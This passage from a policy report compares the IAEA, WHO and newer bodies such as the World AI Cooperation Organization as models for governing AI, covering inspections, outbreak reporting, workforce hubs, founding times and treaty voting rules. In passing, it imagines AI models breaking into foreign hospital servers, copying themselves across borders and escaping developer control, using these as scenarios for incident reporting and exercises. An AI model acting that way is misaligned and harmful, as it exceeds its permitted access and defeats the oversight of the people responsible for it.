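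The sanctions led to negotiations and the 2015 deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The deal took effect in 2016, and the United States withdrew from it in 2018. Wasil concludes that such agreements depend on the attitudes of the leading powers, however good the inspectors are.

By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA said it could not give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. On 12 June the Board again found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed, according to Chronicle India's *IAEA Finds Iran in Non-Compliance with Nuclear Obligations* (2025). The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that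 day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The United States joined the strikes, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating and ended inspections there. Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, according to the IAEA (2025), but stopped all field work in Iran after a new war began on 28 February 2026. In June the IAEA (2026) told its Board that inspectors had resumed work only at the Bushehr power plant. It had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for almost a year.

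The agency still had no access to the bombed sites in November 2026. Reuters reported that the agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. At the Board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran answered that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but said it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

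Brundage, writing during the bombing, took the case as proof that an agency can establish most of the facts and still fail to prevent a crisis. Later events point to a further problem, because the states that tried to enforce the rules militarily also destroyed much of the agency's ability to establish the facts. Fact-finding and enforcement are separate jobs, but military enforcement can undermine fact-finding, since inspectors need a reasonable degree of peace and the cooperation of the state they inspect.

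The record on chemical weapons is similar. Wasil recounts that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can send inspectors at short notice, suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for breaking the ban on these weapons. Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council.

An AI agency that copied this chain of referral would struggle most with the countries it most needed to inspect, because the United States and China could each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves. The agency could still make a violation public, which would be useful to governments, but they would have to do the enforcing. A rival might respond with export controls or a programme of its own.

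### What the comparison implies about form

The critics have shown that AI would be harder to inspect than uranium. That affects which functions an international body could perform, but it doesn't settle whether governments should found an organisation. Afina and Lewis want an agency inspired by the IPCC and would accept either a new body or an expanded existing one, such as the ITU. The AI Frontiers essay favours upgrading existing institutions, and two of its examples, ICAO and the ITU, are themselves treaty organisations.

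The IAEA's history supports the claim that inspectors need binding consent from states. Each expansion of the agency's inspection powers depended on an agreement with the state concerned, and the Additional Protocol still does not apply where a government has refused it. A hosted programme could visit sites by invitation, but it would have no legal right to return if the host country withdrew the invitation. Iran's case shows that a legal right may not secure access either, but it does let other governments point to a clear breach when access is refused.

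The IAEA's history gives much less support to founding an organisation first and expecting its powers to follow. In 1957 the agency had a treaty, a board and a staff, but nothing to inspect. It gained its most important rights from the NPT, a separate treaty that the Statute did nothing to bring about. If governments created an AI organisation now without an agreement on access, it would probably spend its first years on training and technical assistance, which existing agencies can already provide.

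However, when the superpowers' views converged, the agency already had officials who understood the subject, and it launched two comprehensive safeguards systems between 1964 and 1971. Having the agency in place probably saved time. But a preparatory commission or a hosted programme might have kept the same expertise together, and there is no way to test this. As Hatz notes, researchers who use this history are working with a single case.

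The clause that Thailand proposed is more encouraging for a staged design, because it allowed a power that no state wanted in 1956 to come into use 15 years later. Governments that start an AI body inside a host could similarly write into its mandate that any state may invite it to inspect, and that the results will follow a common standard. Inspections would be voluntary at first, but a later treaty could make them compulsory without states having to design them from scratch.

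An inspectorate also does not have to be universal. Euratom had working safeguards before the IAEA did, and Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, inspect each other's plants through a small joint agency. Fischer suggested in a 1997 IAEA Bulletin article that such bodies could do much of the routine work while the IAEA checked that they did it properly. A similar body run by the United States and China would suit AI better than a copy of the IAEA, because it would start with the two countries that a system modelled on nuclear safeguards would exempt.

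## What the WHO comparison supports

WHO has two features that an AI body might copy, though it lacks the IAEA's right to enter sites. As a treaty organisation, it administers the International Health Regulations, which oblige states to report dangerous outbreaks and are a precedent for a new AI organisation. It also hosts workforce hubs for health specialists, which are a precedent for a joint programme. Anyone who cites WHO in this debate therefore needs to specify which feature they mean.

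### A duty to report outbreaks

Representatives of 61 states signed WHO's constitution in New York on 22 July 1946. It entered into force on 7 April 1948, once 26 UN members had ratified it. In the meantime an interim commission of 18 states took over the health work of the League of Nations and helped Egypt fight a cholera epidemic.

On a few subjects, including the international spread of disease, WHO's constitution lets its assembly of member states adopt regulations that bind every member except those that object before a deadline. This power is unusual because an ordinary treaty binds only governments that act to join it.

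The Assembly adopted the current International Health Regulations this way in 2005, and they took effect in 2007. They have 196 parties, according to WHO's *Strengthening the Global Architecture for Health Emergency Preparedness, Response and Resilience* (2022). A similar power would help an AI organisation keep technical rules up to date without seeking approval from dozens of parliaments each time. Only a founding treaty can grant this power, which gives an organisation an advantage over a programme. But the procedure can be slow. In 2022 amendments to the Regulations could still take two years to come into force, and the Assembly then cut the period to one.

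When a government learns of a worrying outbreak, it has 48 hours to assess it by asking four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO can also use reports from the press or other unofficial sources and ask the government to confirm them. The Director-General, advised by a committee of experts, decides whether the event is an international emergency and recommends what states should do. The recommendations are not binding, and WHO cannot punish a state that ignores them or fails to report.

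The questions could be applied to AI fairly easily. Suppose a model being tested in one country breaks into hospital servers in another. This would be serious, unusual and already international, so the government would have to report it. But a health ministry usually hears about an outbreak from its own hospitals and laboratories, whereas the evidence of an AI incident is in the developer's logs. A government would first need a domestic law requiring developers to report incidents to it.

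Governments would also have similar reasons to keep quiet about AI incidents. A country that reports an outbreak early may lose flights and trade within days. WHO acknowledged in 2022 that this tension between reporting and protecting the economy was the main limit on compliance, that the alert system was still too slow, and that states had little incentive to report honestly on their own readiness. It also regretted that the parties had no regular conference to oversee the Regulations. Amendments adopted in 2024 created a committee of the parties, but it supports countries and cannot impose penalties. A government whose leading AI company had caused an incident might fear export bans or lost customers and be tempted to delay reporting it.

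Even so, WHO now raises the alarm much faster than it used to. In 2014 it declared an international emergency over Ebola in West Africa only on 8 August, more than four months after Guinea reported its outbreak. In 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, on 15 May. The Director-General declared an international emergency on 17 May, the expert committee met on 19 May, and formal recommendations followed on 22 May, according to *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*. The 2026 dates run from laboratory confirmation, so they do not show how long the virus had been spreading before then.

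### A new mission or a stronger agency

In 2014, WHO raised the alarm late and had too few people to send and too little money to send them. Governments then tried both options they are now considering for AI, first creating a new body and then giving an existing one a larger role.

On 19 September 2014 the UN Secretary-General set up the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, the first UN mission created for a health emergency. It was based in Accra, outside the three worst-affected countries. It aimed to isolate 70 per cent of patients and make 70 per cent of burials safe within 60 days. The mission closed on 31 July 2015 and handed its remaining work to WHO.

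In 2015, an independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking reviewed WHO's performance and found that it had neither the capacity nor the culture to run a large emergency operation. The panel considered moving the job to a new agency, but thought this would take time and money and that the agency would still depend on WHO's technical knowledge. It therefore recommended a strong emergency centre inside WHO. It credited the UN mission with attracting political attention and funds, but did not want another full mission for a future health crisis.

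WHO's members approved the emergencies programme in May 2016. It has a single chain of command and a single budget, and it can draw on a contingency fund in the first weeks of a crisis. An independent committee, also established in 2016, oversees the programme and now reports to the Assembly every year.

The new arrangement has not solved the problem. After COVID-19, another independent panel concluded that existing institutions had "failed to protect people from a devastating pandemic", a phrase repeated in WHO's *Global health emergency corps framework* (2025). The programme's overseers have regularly warned that it is short of secure funding. The Third World Network, an advocacy group, argues from papers for the May 2026 Assembly that WHO's emergency work is still fragmented (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies*). Bringing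 work under one agency does not guarantee that its departments will work together.

The Ebola reviews are good evidence that a new body can duplicate what an experienced agency already has. They are weaker evidence about AI, because no agency knows advanced AI as well as WHO knew infectious disease. In 2026, no UN agency would be the obvious choice to lead the response to an escaped AI model. The reviews also provide little evidence about treaty organisations, because the Ebola mission was a temporary part of the UN with no members or dues of its own.

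### How WHO runs its workforce hubs

WHO has used several arrangements to find, train and connect specialists.

| Hub | Launch | How it is run | Main funders | Output | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Health Workforce Alliance | 2006 | Partnership with its own board, hosted by WHO in Geneva | Voluntary contributions, mainly from governments | Global forums and a 2008 plan of action on staff shortages | 2016 |
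| Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, Berlin | September 2021 | Part of WHO's emergencies programme | Germany, with an initial $100 million | Tools and networks for detecting outbreaks | None set |
| WHO Academy, Lyon | Announced 2019; campus opened December 2024 | Part of WHO | Mainly France | Online and classroom courses | None set |
| Global Health Emergency Corps | May 2023 | Framework for national workforces, supported by a WHO unit | Gates Foundation and Institute of Philanthropy | Guidance, exercises and coordination of deployments | None set |

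The Alliance was the most independent of the four, and its board set its direction. It brought together governments, donors, professional bodies and campaigners to address a worldwide shortage of health workers. It promoted national workforce plans but did not employ doctors or nurses itself. When its ten-year mandate ended in 2016, a looser network under WHO took over. A hosted programme can therefore close on schedule, at least when its members agree on the date at the start and another body will continue the work.

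The Berlin hub and the Lyon Academy are offices of WHO itself. In each case one rich government offered a site and most of the money, while WHO supplied the staff rules, the name and the connections to other health ministries. This is a simple way to start, because one donor and one agency can agree without waiting for others, but it ties the office to the politics and budget of one country. Opening can take years even with a willing donor. France and WHO announced the Academy in June 2019, and its campus opened five and a half years later, although some online training began earlier.

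The Corps has neither a campus nor a board of its own, and it began with a much more ambitious idea.

### The team that Gates proposed

In *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* (2022), Bill Gates called for a permanent Global Epidemic Response and Mobilization team, or GERM. It would have about 3,000 full-time specialists, from epidemiologists to logistics experts and diplomats, and cost about $1 billion a year. WHO would manage the team, and many of its members would work from national public health institutes. Between outbreaks they would run drills and help countries prepare.

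Scott Dowell joined WHO in November 2023 to set up the Corps, after ten years at the Gates Foundation. In CSIS's *WHO Senior Advisor Dr. Scott Dowell on the Global Health Emergency Corps* (2024), he explained Gates's reasoning that a pandemic is a trillion-dollar problem, so the world should spend at least a billion dollars a year on preventing one. Gates also thought people should be paid to prepare, instead of doing it as a side job. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had a similar idea, which he called a "pandemic army".

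WHO was already planning a different kind of workforce, which countries would own but could deploy abroad. It published its proposals in May 2022, in the same week as Gates's book. The workforce would build on existing networks, such as the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which sends experts from many institutions to outbreaks. That October, Tedros said that a "rapidly deployable" corps should build on the Emergency Medical Teams, groups of doctors, nurses and support staff that WHO classifies against common standards (Global Issues' *New WHO strategy aims to strengthen rapid response to health emergencies* (2022)).

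WHO launched the Corps at the World Health Assembly in May 2023. In the following months, countries and regional bodies stressed that national authorities must stay in charge. In 2024 WHO brought together experts from 15 countries and several networks to write the framework. They held six online consultations, then tested the draft on a fictional emergency at a workshop in Montreux. WHO published the framework in 2025 with funding from the Gates Foundation.

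By then the Corps was no longer a team. The framework says outright that it is not a separate entity or network. It defines the Corps as the experts in every country who already work on health emergencies, together with the arrangements through which they coordinate. Each country is supposed to organise its own people at three levels:

1. an emergency workforce of permanent staff and others on call;
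2. surge teams that can move to another region or country;
3. a few senior leaders who know their counterparts abroad.

WHO asks governments to do four things voluntarily: identify those leaders, train teams to compatible standards, pay for a workforce of the right size and commit to sending teams abroad as part of coordinated efforts.

The difference would matter most in a crisis that affected many countries. Suppose an outbreak begins in one country and reaches three neighbours. The manager of Gates's team could send 200 people from its own payroll. The head of the WHO unit behind the Corps would have to ask governments to release their experts, and each government could refuse. If the outbreak then reached the countries that had lent experts, they would want them back while other countries still needed them. However, the Corps costs far less to run centrally, and a minister is more likely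 to trust experts who work in the same ministry.

Even the simplest step, identifying whom to contact, proved difficult. Dowell told CSIS that WHO had asked countries to name the two to five people their president or prime minister would call in at the start of a pandemic. Most said they would have to get back to him. This discouraged him at first, but he came to see asking the question as a useful job for WHO. Governments would probably find it at least as hard to say whom they would call about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

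### Mpox, two exercises and an epidemic

WHO first activated the Corps in October 2024, during an outbreak in Africa of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. WHO and an association of national public health institutes assessed the emergency workforce in eight countries and found 22 gaps, in areas such as epidemiology and infection control. By mid-October, WHO had sent 56 experts, some of them from the African Volunteers Health Corps. *Sovereignty, equity, solidarity* (Dowell, Schmachtel and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect "modest". A dashboard now tracks mpox deployments, including those that governments arrange directly with one another.

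The same article goes much further and suggests that the Corps might have curtailed the COVID-19 pandemic early if it had existed in January 2020. Its main evidence is that places with experience of SARS, such as Singapore and Vietnam, responded well at first, but they did so without a Corps. For the Corps to have had this effect, other governments would have had to accept the same advice at the same time, which they failed to do in 2020. Many of the article's authors work for WHO, and one works for the Gates Foundation.

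Exercise Polaris, on 3 and 4 April 2025, was the first simulation of the Corps in action. In the scenario, members of an Arctic expedition find a well-preserved woolly mammoth and a new virus begins to spread. Countries practised sharing information, requesting surge teams and agreeing on a response. They also used AI and disease models. *Global Health Emergency Corps*, a presentation by Dowell (2025), gives an example in which each patient infects two others, 40 per cent of patients need intensive care, and 80 of the 100 available beds are full. Fifty patients at once would fill the remaining 20 beds. Participants could then see what would happen if control measures cut the number of people each patient infected to 1.4, or if hospitals added beds.

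Fifteen countries and more than 350 health emergency experts took part in the WHO-led pandemic exercise, and other countries observed (CIDRAP's *WHO-led pandemic exercise, vaccines for Nigeria meningitis outbreak, polio cases in Chad*). The 15 included Canada, Germany, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Uganda, but not the United States or China. A year earlier, Dowell had called both countries' participation very important, and the United States has since left WHO.

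Polaris II, held on 22 and 23 April 2026, was larger. It involved 600 experts from 26 countries and territories and more than 25 partner organisations, and this time the threat was a fictional bacterium (EMPHNET's *Practicing today for tomorrow’s emergencies*). Brunei tested surveillance linked to its airport, and Malaysia managed simulated shortages of clinical and laboratory staff. Partner organisations listed in a survey what they could offer, and organisers matched these offers to countries' needs during the exercise. An after-action report was to follow, according to WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026).

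Exercises like these can show that a phone number is out of date, that two countries use different forms, or that nobody has the authority to approve a deployment. These problems are worth finding, and a simulation is an inexpensive way to find them. But the countries had volunteered and knew the dates in advance. No minister had to report a real outbreak and lose the tourist season, or send nurses abroad while patients waited at home. Dowell and colleagues write that participants in the first exercise managed to "effectively control" the pandemic, but the organisers had chosen how the virus would behave.

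Within weeks, the Corps faced a real test in Congo's Ebola outbreak. Congo declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026, WHO launched a strategy for the Corps in Geneva the next day, and the Director-General declared an international emergency on 17 May. The strategy mainly aims for every country to have organised, trained, exercised and connected 10 per cent of its health workforce for emergencies by 2030. Ethiopia, Germany and Brazil co-hosted the launch, and participants called for more domestic and international investment (WHO's *Building an emergency-ready health workforce by 2030* (2026)).

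The world had roughly 65 million health workers in 2020, so 10 per cent would be about 6.5 million people, compared with 3,000 in Gates's team. Gates wanted new full-time posts with a budget, whereas most of the 6.5 million would be existing staff with some training who could be called on. A government could get close to the target by running short courses and updating its lists, and still be unable to send anyone abroad.

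*Ebola in DR Congo* (Silveiro, 2026), a UN News report, said the response was still insufficient a month after the outbreak began. *Field Investigation of the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Disease (BDBV) Outbreak* lists shortages of trained personnel, transport, protective resources and treatment facilities, as well as attacks on response teams. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, making this the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record.

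The epidemic shows that three years after the Corps was launched, there could still be too few trained people in the right place even when the international alarm was prompt. But it would be unfair to judge the Corps by the epidemic, because there was no licensed vaccine or specific treatment for this virus and eastern Congo is a conflict zone. Uganda, which had taken part in the first Polaris exercise, ended its outbreak on 27 August after only 20 confirmed cases (*National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*). The Corps shouldn't be credited with that success, since most of Uganda's cases were imported and the country had dealt with Ebola several times before.

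### How AI proposals use WHO

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) use WHO as a source of rules in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. They compare AI with nuclear safety, climate change, trade, public health, aviation and shipping. They take from WHO the idea of a system for sharing information, warning early of risks and coordinating a quick response across borders. They list two WHO instruments, the International Health Regulations and the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. They associate capacity-building help with the IAEA.

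The tobacco convention binds only states that ratify it, whereas the Regulations bind every member state that does not reject them. The United States signed the convention in 2004 but never ratified it, yet it was bound by the Regulations because it did not reject them. An AI proposal that cites both as WHO's "framework" leaves out this opt-out procedure, which did most to make the Regulations nearly universal. However, governments now know about the procedure, and they might refuse to give an AI assembly the same power or object to its rules as soon as it adopted them.

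Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want a monitoring network under a multilateral framework such as the UN's, in which developers and governments would disclose new capabilities and safety incidents. They also call for regular joint tests of the most advanced models and for shared testing tools that national regulators could use. They do not propose copying any existing institution, because they think AI changes too quickly and affects too many fields.

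These plans would need many skilled people to decide whether incident reports are credible, run the joint tests, and explain the results to regulators who have never tested a model. Disease reporting depends on the same kind of staff. When WHO reviewed the Regulations in 2022, it found that too many countries lacked the capacity to protect their own people or warn others in time. An AI reporting rule without a trained workforce would have the same weakness, and it would be worst in countries with no AI institute.

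Workforce hubs nevertheless seem to get little attention in the wider debate. Maas and Villalobos found capacity-building bodies too rare in AI proposals to include in their survey, and the UN High-level Advisory Body's network of training centres is one of the few prominent ideas that resemble a hub. Governments now rank capacity-building first, so the hubs may be the more useful half of the WHO comparison.

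### Training evaluators and inspectors

An evaluator tests what an AI model can do and how it behaves, while an inspector checks whether a developer or a government is keeping to an agreement. Both need technical training, but an inspector also needs a right of access and rules on evidence and secrecy.

A hub could train evaluators without a treaty. Much of the work can be taught on models that anyone can download, so trainees would not need access to companies' closely guarded systems. The best precedents are the WHO Academy for courses and WHO's Emergency Medical Teams for common standards. A country hit by an earthquake can accept a foreign medical team more readily if WHO has already checked that the team can run a field hospital. Similarly, a small country could ask for an accredited team to test a model before its hospitals or tax office used it, and could rely on the results even if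 it could not repeat the tests itself.

Exercises would transfer even more easily. Officials from 20 countries could spend two days responding to an invented incident, such as a model that copies itself to servers in several countries. They would learn who has the authority to order a data centre to disconnect a machine, and how to reach that person at night. The planners would need a host agency and a modest budget, and the United States and China could take part without revealing anything about their models.

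The Corps is a poor guide to finding AI evaluators. WHO can ask a country to organise a tenth of its health workers because they already exist. Experienced evaluators of advanced AI are scarce, and many work for the companies that build the models or for a few national institutes. In most countries, an AI hub would have to create a workforce of evaluators before it could connect them.

The hub would then have to keep the evaluators it trained. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose it trains 60 a year and wants 350, about the number of inspectors the IAEA has. If nobody left, it would reach 350 in six years. If 10 per cent left each year for better-paid jobs, it would take nine. If 20 per cent left each year, the number would level off at 300, short of the target. A hub next to a booming industry would therefore need money for salaries and careers as well as courses, which would make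 it more like the permanent team that Gates wanted and WHO did not build.

Inspectors' loyalty is another problem. Experts who go to an outbreak through WHO's networks often remain employees of their home institutions. This is rarely a concern when they are tracing infections, because they and the host country both want the outbreak to end. It would be a serious concern if an engineer on loan from one government had to examine a rival's most advanced model. The developer would worry about theft, and other governments would question whose interests the engineer's report served. Inspectors employed by the international organisation itself would be easier to accept.

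Training inspectors at a hub could be worthwhile even without a treaty that gives them access to sites. The preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban trains inspectors for a treaty that is not yet in force. It rehearsed full inspections at a former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in 2008 and in Jordan in 2014, each time with the host's consent. A hosted AI hub could hold similar rehearsals with a willing government and company, so that the methods and some of the people would be ready if states later agreed to let inspectors in.

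## Which design starts sooner

An existing agency could train evaluators and rehearse inspections well before any treaty gave inspectors a right of entry. Supporters of joint programmes often claim more broadly that a hosted body starts sooner whatever its task. Testing that claim requires deciding what counts as starting, because a body can pass three possible starting points years apart.

The founding decision comes when governments or agencies commit to the new body, usually by signing a treaty or adopting a resolution. Legal existence begins when the treaty enters into force. For a hosted body, the nearest equivalent is the day its host's legal cover begins. The first useful output is the first report, inspection or deployment that people outside the body can use, and a country that needs help has to wait until then.

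### Eleven founding times

The table below shows the number of months from the first formal proposal to each milestone. For example, Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 and governments approved its Statute in October 1956, 34 months later. The count ignores days, so any figure may be out by up to a month.

| Body | Form | First formal proposal | Founding decision | Legal existence or host's cover | First useful output |
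|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Treaty | May 1945 | Jul 1946 (14) | Apr 1948 (35) | Cholera aid to Egypt, Sep 1947 (28) |
| IAEA | Treaty | Dec 1953 | Oct 1956 (34) | Jul 1957 (43) | First inspection, 1962 (97–108) |
| High Seas Treaty bodies | Treaty | Jun 2015 | Jun 2023 (96) | Jan 2026 (127) | First conference still to come in Sep 2026 (over 135) |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty | Jul 2025 | Jul 2026 (12) | Unconfirmed | None reported by Nov 2026 (over 16) |
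| IPCC | Hosted | Jun 1987 | Jun 1988 (12) | Nov 1988 (17) | First assessment, Aug 1990 (38) |
| UNAIDS | Hosted | May 1993 | Jul 1994 (14) | Jan 1996 (32) | Jan 1996 or later (32 or more) |
| Global Partnership on AI | Hosted | Dec 2018 | Jun 2020 (18) | Jun 2020 (18) | First expert reports, Dec 2020 (24) |
| Global Health Emergency Corps | Hosted | May 2022 | May 2023 (12) | May 2023 (12) | First activation, Oct 2024 (29) |
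| Global Initiative on AI for Health | Hosted | Jul 2023 | Jul 2023 (0) | Jul 2023 (0) | Brief on traditional medicine, Jul 2025 (24) |
| International AI Safety Report | Hosted by one government | Nov 2023 | Nov 2023 (0) | Nov 2023 (0) | Interim report, May 2024 (6) |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Hosted | Sep 2024 | Sep 2024 (0) | Aug 2025 (11) | First report, Jul 2026 (22) |

Deciding which event counts as the first formal proposal takes some judgement. For WHO, the starting point is the declaration by Brazil and China at the San Francisco conference that founded the UN. For the High Seas Treaty, it is the General Assembly's decision to negotiate the treaty. For UNAIDS, it is the World Health Assembly's request for a study of a joint programme. For the UN panel, it is the advisory body's final report, which came out in the same month as the Global Digital Compact.

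The two forms differ most in how long they took to exist legally. The hosted bodies took 0 to 32 months to get legal cover, while the three treaty bodies known to have reached that point took 35, 43 and 127 months. The two forms overlap in how long they took to reach a founding decision. China and its partners signed the treaty for the World AI Cooperation Organization after 12 months, which is also the median for the seven hosted bodies.

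Output matters most to a government in a hurry. Hosted bodies do well on this measure, but they are not quick. Their median time to first output is 24 months, and even after the founding decision they took between 6 and 26 months to produce anything. A hosted programme does not have to wait for ratification, but somebody still has to recruit experts, agree a work plan and find money.

Hosted bodies also vary widely in speed. Three of them assess science, and they took 6, 22 and 38 months to publish. Britain alone settled the procedures for the International AI Safety Report, the General Assembly had to negotiate its panel's terms, and governments approve the IPCC's summary. The work takes longer when more governments have to agree, and when they have to agree more often, even if nothing needs ratifying.

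A treaty body can also start work before enough states have ratified its treaty. WHO's interim commission was helping Egypt about seven months before the WHO constitution entered into force.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest treaty organisation in the table, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is also the only one made for AI. The Chinese government proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. In June 2026 officials in Beijing were still describing the preparations, and no other country formally announced that it would join until the signing, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

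Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 355 days after the proposal, with Guterres present. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the official account. President Xi Jinping announced the organisation's creation the day after the signing. Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

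Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. It gives the organisation four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI in a people-centred way that makes it available to all;
- to expand international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment;
- to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI;
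- to deal collectively with AI's risks while promoting safe and trustworthy systems.

The organisation would match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, help countries build their own capacity, coordinate technical standards and national strategies, and encourage open-source development. It would cover only civilian AI. None of the functions Magliveras lists involves inspecting developers or data centres.

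Chinese officials have stressed that the organisation would require little of its members. A report by the state broadcaster CCTV, republished by Haikou Net (2026), describes it as a platform for exchange and cooperation. According to the report, joining would not affect a country's dealings with third parties or place unnecessary constraints on its AI development. The report puts capacity-building first among three priorities, ahead of matching supply and demand and supporting the UN's role in AI governance.

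Magliveras thinks the organisation could eventually adopt binding principles and guidelines without another treaty. Its function of coordinating "governance rules" leaves some room for that. But governments that joined on the assurance that it would impose few constraints would have good reason to resist and could vote against them.

#### Organs and money

The agreement creates a Council of member states, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, approves new members, and can set up subsidiary bodies and admit observers. The agreement leaves most of the detail, including the chairperson's powers, to rules that the Council has yet to write. Postponing unsettled arguments in this way is one way for delegations to finish a treaty within a year.

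Members owe annual contributions. The Council will set them by reference to the classes that states already occupy in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and it may also consider a state's level of development and capacity to pay. The postal union has ten contribution classes, plus one for the least developed countries, and each class carries a number of units. A state's bill is its units multiplied by the price of one unit:

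*price of one unit = budget ÷ total units held by all members*

Suppose the organisation adopts a budget of $12 million and its members hold 120 units between them. One unit then costs $100,000, so a state in a 20-unit class owes $2 million and a state in a one-unit class owes $100,000. If the members that have ratified so far hold only 60 units, the price doubles and the larger state owes $4 million. (These figures are invented.)

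Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the postal model. They may have chosen it partly for speed. Almost every country already has a contribution class in the postal union, so the new organisation's members can start from those classes and avoid a long negotiation over how much each can afford to pay.

The Council may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, as long as it does not distort the organisation's purposes. A wealthy sponsor could therefore pay for the organisation to start before the dues arrive. Cooperative projects can also earn revenue.

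#### Has it started?

Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, had joined WAICO's original 29 by the time SESEC, the European standards bodies' office in China, published its briefing *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Five of the eight signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

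These founding members have signed the agreement but may not have ratified it. It enters into force after three ratifications, and two countries are known to have approved it domestically. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026. On 9 November, the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify it, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

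Russia followed by government decree. The official legal portal published the text on 18 November, according to the news agency Sputnik (2026). The decree instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government of Russia's acceptance, the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026) reports. This notification matters because approval at home does not by itself bind a state towards the others. Neither government has mentioned a third acceptance, so the organisation's legal existence remains unconfirmed.

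China and Russia both moved quickly. China ratified the treaty 113 days after signing it, and Russia issued its decree after 125 days. A treaty doesn't always need a parliamentary debate first, especially when it requires little of a state beyond paying its dues.

There is no sign yet of useful output from the new organisation. SESEC found it still settling its leadership and governance, and in November the foreign ministry still spoke of getting it into operation. Since July it has only gathered signatures. The hosted bodies in the table with the most similar work, the health initiative and the Emergency Corps, took 24 and 29 months to produce useful output. If the new organisation has trained officials or completed a project by July 2027, it will have matched the quicker of the two despite needing a treaty.

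### How few votes can decide

A threshold of three lets the organisation begin early, but very few governments might then take its first decisions. The Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of all members. It tries to decide by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting.

Magliveras calculates that one vote could carry a decision in a body of three members, and 13 votes in a body of 29. Both figures are too low because he appears to round fractions down. A two-thirds requirement means at least two-thirds, so fractions must be rounded up.

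With three members, the quorum is two. If only two attend and both vote, a two-thirds majority requires both votes, because one is only half. If all three vote, two votes are enough, so any two members can outvote the third.

With 29 members, the two-thirds quorum is 20. If exactly 20 attend and vote, a proposal needs 14 votes for a two-thirds majority. If all 29 vote, it needs 20.

Abstentions can reduce the number of votes needed. In ordinary UN practice, "present and voting" covers only members that vote for or against, so a member that abstains counts towards the quorum but not towards the majority. The Council could adopt a different definition in its rules. Under the usual one, if 20 of 29 members attend and five abstain, 15 are voting and 10 votes are enough. If two of three members attend and one abstains, the other can decide alone. Magliveras's single vote is therefore possible,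 but only if another member attends and abstains.

He warns that with three members the organisation would turn into a bilateral arrangement. The corrected figures weaken this warning a little, since no member, including China, could pass anything if the other two opposed it. The larger worry is that two governments could adopt the financial regulations, the rules of procedure and the first scale of dues, and the 35 or so signatories that ratified later would inherit them. They could then change the rules only with a two-thirds majority.

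This gives the other signatories a reason to ratify quickly, though a cautious government might equally stay out until it has seen what the first members write.

### Three ratifications, or sixty

Other treaties have set the bar much higher, and the results don't follow the number in any simple way.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | Entry into force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
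| WHO constitution | 26 UN members | Jul 1946 | Apr 1948 | 21 |
| IAEA Statute | 18, including three of five named powers | Oct 1956 | Jul 1957 | 9 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 named states | Sep 1996 | Not in force | Over 360 |
| High Seas Treaty | 60 | Sep 2023 | Jan 2026 | 28 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 5, including three Council of Europe members | Sep 2024 | Not before Dec 2026 | At least 27 |
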